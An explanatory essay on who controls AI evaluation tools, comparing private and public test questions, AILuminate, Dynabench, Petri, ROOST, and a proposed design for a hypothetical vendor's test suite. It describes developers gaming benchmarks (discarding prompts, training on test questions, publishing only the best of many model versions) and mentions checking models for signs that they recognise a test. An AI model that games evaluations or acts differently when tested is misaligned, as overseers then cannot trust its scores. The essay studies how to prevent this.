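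Every remaining prompt is reasonable, and the harness's code hasn't changed. If the prompts are private, the competitor's engineers have only the score. Seeing the prompts might let them notice that some kinds of request were missing and write their own. Larch could also train its model on the private prompts, which its competitors could not do. Forking the harness would not help them, because the fork would not include the prompts.

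Even when a test is public, outsiders struggle to check whether a model has memorised it. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes the statistical methods for detecting memorisation as noisy and contested. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers who publish scores on public tests should release their training data or report how much of the test it contains. With a private test, the developer has the training data and the test's owner has the questions, so neither can measure the overlap without the other's help.

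How much this matters depends on who relies on the result. The pharmacy company can write 200 prompts of its own, keep them private and run them on an open harness. Nobody else has to trust the score, so secrecy has little downside for the company. If a public ranking uses private questions, though, buyers have to trust whoever holds them. A leaky public test could easily be better than a private one owned by a lab with a model in the ranking. On BrowseComp, the leaks that Anthropic corrected had added a quarter of a point to the score, while Larch gained a 5-point lead by discarding 50 prompts.

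An independent owner would have less reason to cheat, but could still make mistakes that nobody else could find. Publishing each set of questions after replacing it would let outsiders check old scores, although by then many buyers would already have chosen a model.

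## Opening some parts and withholding others

Partial openness means deciding separately whether to publish each component of a tool, and saying publicly who holds anything the owner withholds. For example, Larch could publish its harness but keep half of its test questions secret and have someone else hold them.

Opening some parts of a tool and withholding others differs from source-available licensing, under which a competitor's engineers could find the shortened reply limit in Larch's harness but might not be allowed to run a corrected version. If the harness were open and only the questions were secret, they could fork it.

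Opening part of a product is also different from calling the whole product open source. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes AILuminate, the nonprofit's set of safety tests, as open source. The code is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the official test uses confidential prompts and a private evaluator. MLCommons lists which parts of each test are public, so a careful reader wouldn't be misled. A company that used the label without such a list would get credit for openness without letting anyone check the parts that decide the score.

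In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a test's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private and publishing its design (what the test is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works roughly like this. Its owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

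Some people would open everything because they think any hidden part can conceal a bias, and they would deal with leaks by constantly adding questions. Others would keep everything secret because they care more about getting an accurate score than about whether outsiders can reproduce it.

It also matters who withholds the test material. The US standards agency NIST, which has no commercial stake in the results, hides the images in its face-recognition tests, often even after a test is over. Scale AI ranks models on private questions and also supplies training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues worry that its clients' models may have been trained on tasks similar to those questions.

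### AILuminate's public and hidden prompts

AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives harmful replies in 12 categories, including violent crime, privacy and specialised advice on subjects such as health. A cloud service sends the chatbot one prompt at a time, and an evaluator made of several classifiers judges the replies. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public set and a hidden set. Developers can use the public prompts to improve their models, while the hidden ones make it harder to score well just by fitting a model to the test.

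Users can run four versions:

| Version | Prompts | Evaluator | Can users publish the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, under an open licence | Open, such as Meta's Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' own licence | Open | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' own licence | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

The grade depends on how a chatbot compares with reference models, which are among the best openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters. According to MLCommons, a chatbot is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many harmful replies as the reference, "Fair" if it gives more than that but no more than three times as many, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that also does so on 2% is Good.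 If MLCommons switched to a reference that did so on only 1%, the same chatbot would be Fair. Whoever chooses the reference therefore has some power over every grade.

MLCommons, which its members control, makes those choices. Its *Join Our Community* explains that representatives of voting members can stand for the board and vote in its elections. Anyone can become an affiliate, but affiliates take part silently, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*. The pharmacy company would have to pay for a vote. *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* (Kanter, 2024) announced that the members had re-elected the board in 2024 and that the academic seat had gone to Vijay Janapa Reddi of Harvard. The members may have been satisfied with the board, or perhaps few people wanted to serve on it.

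MLCommons also owns the AILuminate name, and its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid users to publish results from the demo or practice tests. This presumably stops companies from passing off a practice score as an official grade, but it also makes criticism harder. A developer who thought the private evaluator was unfair couldn't publish practice scores as evidence without breaking the rules.

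Users who wanted to leave AILuminate could take the code and the 1,200 demo prompts, but they would have to replace the hidden prompts and the private evaluator, and find another name. AILuminate is therefore only partly forkable, and users would lose the parts that produce official grades.

### Dynabench and Petri under new owners

MLCommons took over its other relevant project, Dynabench, from Meta in 2022. On Dynabench, people write examples that humans find easy but a model gets wrong, and researchers use them to test later models. By the time of the handover, users had contributed more than 500,000 examples, all free for anyone to use.

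Meta handed over the project whole. The old code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, directs contributors to the new one, and MLCommons kept the name. According to its announcement, MLCommons later put Dynabench under the same working group as DataPerf, a related project. MLCommons' members elect the working groups' chairs and help fund the organization's work through dues. Anyone who disliked the new arrangement could copy the examples and continue elsewhere. Hartmann and colleagues contrast this with Perspective, which Jigsaw is shutting down rather than handing over. They want three scholarly associations to set up a permanent body that could take custody of tools their owners retire.

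Petri's transfer is more recent. Petri tests a model, called the target, by having other models talk to it and grade it. A user supplies a short instruction called a seed, for example to imitate someone in a manic episode who wants encouragement. An auditor model invents the details and talks with the target for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for traits such as flattery and cites the messages that led to each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 seeds and 38 traits, all public.

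Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it transferred development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now works on Petri with the UK AI Security Institute. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic gave up direct control of the tool. When it announced the transfer, Anthropic did not say who appoints Meridian's board, who funds it or who owns the Petri name. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell how independent Meridian is.

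Because users could copy the whole tool, they have less need to trust Meridian Labs than if it kept any of it secret. They would still need models to run it. The main example in Meridian's instructions uses one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge, with an OpenAI model as the target. Users can choose other models, but anyone who copies the example will be using Anthropic's models to grade a competitor's. Meridian also warns that model providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so a lab could cut off a tester even if there were no dispute about the software.

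Publishing all the seeds makes it easier for a developer to train a model on the test. The auditor improvises each conversation, so memorisation is probably less useful than it would be with fixed questions. A user who wants more protection can write private seeds and run them with the public code.

### ROOST's funders and committee

ROOST exists partly because a company captured a shared tool. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a service that checked other companies' platforms for spam and abuse, and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own tools. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reports that ROOST began with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. Its partners agreed to use its tools and contribute code. Meta, Reddit and Snap did not join.

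A technical committee settles disputes that contributors can't resolve among themselves. Bertucio, in *Open by Design*, writes that ROOST recruited the first members itself and would work out with them, towards the end of their term, how to choose their successors. She calls this approach "minimum viable governance", in which ROOST adds rules only when a project needs them. This is sensible for a young project with few staff, but people will start to depend on the tools before it is settled who picks the committee. Bertucio doesn't explain how ROOST chooses its board.

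A funder would gain fairly little by capturing ROOST's software, since a platform that left ROOST would keep its copy and lose mainly updates and support. ROOST has also decided not to develop new detection models.

However, ROOST chooses which outside models to promote. The first was gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, which is one of ROOST's funders. OpenAI may have been the first to offer a suitable model, but a small competitor could reasonably ask whether ROOST would have given its model the same attention.

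### Tests that are blind on both sides

When the pharmacy company tests a closed model in the usual way, it can't see the model's weights, but the lab can see the company's questions when they reach the lab's servers. AILuminate has the same weakness. Its official test requires a model available through a hosting service or an online interface, so a developer that hosts its own model receives the hidden prompts. If the lab gave the tester the weights instead, the lab wouldn't see the questions, but the tester could copy the model.

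*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) calls for "double-blindness", in which the evaluator would have no direct access to the model's parameters and the developer wouldn't know exactly which tests the evaluator ran. The document came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

They leave the engineering open. One possible method uses a sealed computer that a third party operates:

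1. The lab and the tester agree on a version of an open harness, and both inspect its code.
2. The lab loads its encrypted weights and the tester loads encrypted questions. The computer can decrypt both, but nobody can log in to read them.
3. The harness puts the questions to the model and scores the replies.
4. Only the scores leave the computer. The third party keeps the replies, still encrypted, in case of a dispute.

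Neither side can see what the other has loaded, so both have to trust the program that connects them. A closed harness from Larch would undermine the arrangement, because Larch could write it to send the questions back to Larch. The replies also have to be saved. If Larch's harness cut a competitor's refusals short, the competitor would need the replies to show what had happened.

Secrecy on both sides also causes problems. To check a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, testers would need either some access to the parameters or a tool that runs the check for them inside the sealed computer. Running a leading model outside its developer's data centre would be expensive, and the developer may fear theft. Song and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of evaluation needs.

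As a cheaper option, the pharmacy company could open an ordinary account and mix its test questions with normal traffic. This would hide less, because the lab would still receive the questions, but it might not notice which ones belonged to a test.

### A design for Larch's suite

Suppose Larch sells a chatbot and also supplies hundreds of other companies with a harness, test questions, a classifier and a monitor. It agrees to give some of these parts to an independent nonprofit, the holder. The table shows one way to divide them.

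| Component | What Larch or the holder publishes | What the holder keeps | When the holder releases it | Failure this guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | All code, default settings and a log of changes, under a permissive licence | The account that controls downloads | The account passes to a new steward if the users vote for one | A hidden default that favours Larch, or a fork that nobody can find |
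| Test questions | A random half | The other half | Every year, when it replaces them | Memorised answers, or questions chosen to suit Larch |
| Classifier weights | Nothing, but approved researchers can test the classifier | A working copy, with the training code, data and annotation rules | When Larch withdraws or neglects the classifier, and only to a new operator | Attackers practising in private, or a sudden shutdown |
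| Monitor rules | The engine and some sample rules | Rules that users choose to share with one another | A year after users stop using them | Spammers reading live rules, or newcomers starting with nothing |
| Thresholds | The pass mark for each test, before anyone takes it | Nothing, since each company sets its own alert limits | Never, for limits in use | A pass mark moved to suit Larch, or attackers staying just below a limit |
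| Logs | Replies to the public questions | Replies to the hidden questions | With the questions | Scores nobody can check |
| Trademark | The conditions for using it | The name | It passes to a successor if the holder closes | A changed test under an old name, or a fair fork shut out of the market |

#### Questions and pass marks

Outside writers have to draft the questions, because Larch could train its chatbot on any it wrote itself. Suppose they write 2,000. Before testing any model, the holder publishes a digital fingerprint of the full list, a short code that would change if the list did. The holder then publishes 1,000 questions chosen by public lottery. A year later, when the holder publishes the rest, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the holder hasn't dropped any.

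Truong and colleagues would keep scoring thresholds secret too. They point to Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, whose published formula gives developers a target. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest. But publishing a pass mark in advance stops Larch, or the holder, from choosing it after seeing the scores, and limiting attempts is a more direct way to stop developers from testing many versions and publishing the best. Suppose a lab has 27 versions of a model, each of which refuses 90% of bad requests, and tests each version on 200 fresh ones. The best version would score about 94% by luck alone. The holder should therefore allow one or two official attempts per model and publish every result.

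#### The classifier

Hartmann and colleagues want a successor to Perspective to be open source, with weights, training data and labelling instructions that outsiders can audit, because scientists who use it for research need to know why it gives the scores it does. The pharmacy company uses its classifier to stop people who are trying to get past it, and secrecy slows those people down. It might therefore make sense to open a model for research but withhold the same model when it is used for enforcement. If researchers started to use Larch's classifier as a measure, the holder could publish an old version that no company still relied on.

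The triggers have to be events that outsiders can check, or Larch will dispute them. Three would cover most of the danger:

- Larch ends the service or cuts off a user who has kept to the terms.
- Larch leaves a serious reported weakness without a repair for 90 days.
- Larch sells the classifier to a buyer the holder hasn't approved.

A panel with no members from Larch decides whether one of these has happened. If it has, the weights go to a new operator, which runs the classifier for everyone. If nobody will take on the job, each user gets a private copy. That should be the last resort, since the weights are likely to leak when there are hundreds of copies.

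The holder also has to know that its copy works. Larch should send each new version within a week, and the holder should run it on saved examples to check that it reproduces the published scores. Otherwise the users might discover a missing file only after a shutdown.

#### Logs and the name

The monitor's logs contain customers' messages, some about their health. Each company keeps its own logs and deletes them on a fixed schedule, and no trigger releases them. Companies can publish totals, such as the number of alerts and the share that were mistakes. Exposing patients' messages to audit a spam filter would be hard to justify, even though withholding the logs limits what outsiders can check.

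The rules for the name should be looser than MLCommons' rules for AILuminate. Anyone could publish a score from the public questions if they said which version they used and that the score was unofficial. A fork could call itself compatible if it reproduced a published set of results, so the hospital group wouldn't have to judge each fork.

### When the holder is captured

Larch's users now depend on the holder, and somebody has to fund the holder. Labs are the obvious candidates because they have money and an interest in testing, but a holder that needs their money may be reluctant to offend them.

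Existing organisations show why people might worry. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons plans to offer developers private benchmarks as a service and condense the results into a risk label for buyers. Google and Microsoft develop models that the programme might grade, and the label will have more influence if buyers adopt it, as MLCommons urges them to. None of this shows that MLCommons has favoured anyone, and a group of rivals is harder to capture than a nonprofit with one sponsor, since Microsoft would probably object to a test that favoured Google.

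Rivals may still agree on a test that is easy for all of them. AILuminate's main safety test covers a single prompt and reply, so it can't detect a chatbot that gives in on the thirtieth attempt. MLCommons states this limit openly and says in its technical guide that longer conversations need more work. But members who wanted to avoid an embarrassing test could delay it indefinitely, and outsiders would see much the same result.

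Spreading the funding, as Hartmann and colleagues recommend, helps with the narrower problem of dependence on a single funder. If a holder costs $3 million a year to run and Larch pays $1.8 million, Larch can close it by leaving. If ten funders pay $300,000 each, the holder can survive losing one. But if eight of the ten are AI labs, they can still close it by leaving together. The holder would be safer if labs supplied less than half its income and paid several years in advance. Hospitals, insurers and governments would have to provide the rest, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

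The usual reply is that a captured holder can do only limited damage if the core of the tool is forkable. Larch's users could take the harness, the monitor's engine, the 1,000 public questions and every retired set, and appoint a new holder, but they would lose the current hidden questions. If each new question costs $100 to write and check, replacing them would cost $100,000, or $200 each for 500 users. The reply is weaker for AILuminate, whose users would have to replace a private evaluator and 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, and stronger for Petri, which has no hidden questions.

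The random split between public and hidden questions helps users notice that something is wrong, which they have to do before they leave. If the holder secretly dropped 50 hidden questions to favour Larch, as Larch did with its own private prompts, Larch's model would score 95% on the hidden half but only 90% on the public half. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large, since the standard error of the difference between two random halves of this size is about 1.2 points. Memorisation can't explain the gap either, because it would raise the score on the public half. Anyone could make this comparison if users were free to publish their practice scores, but AILuminate's users are not.

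A forkable core doesn't protect the classifier, because users can't copy weights they don't have. A captured holder could refuse to release them after Larch shut the service down, or leak them to a friend. Larch could reduce both risks by encrypting the copy and dividing the key among three organisations, so that any two could unlock the copy. If each had a 5% chance of being captured, independently of the others, the chance that at least two were captured would be about 0.7%. If Larch funded all three, their chances of being captured would no longer be independent, and the risk could be close to 5% again.
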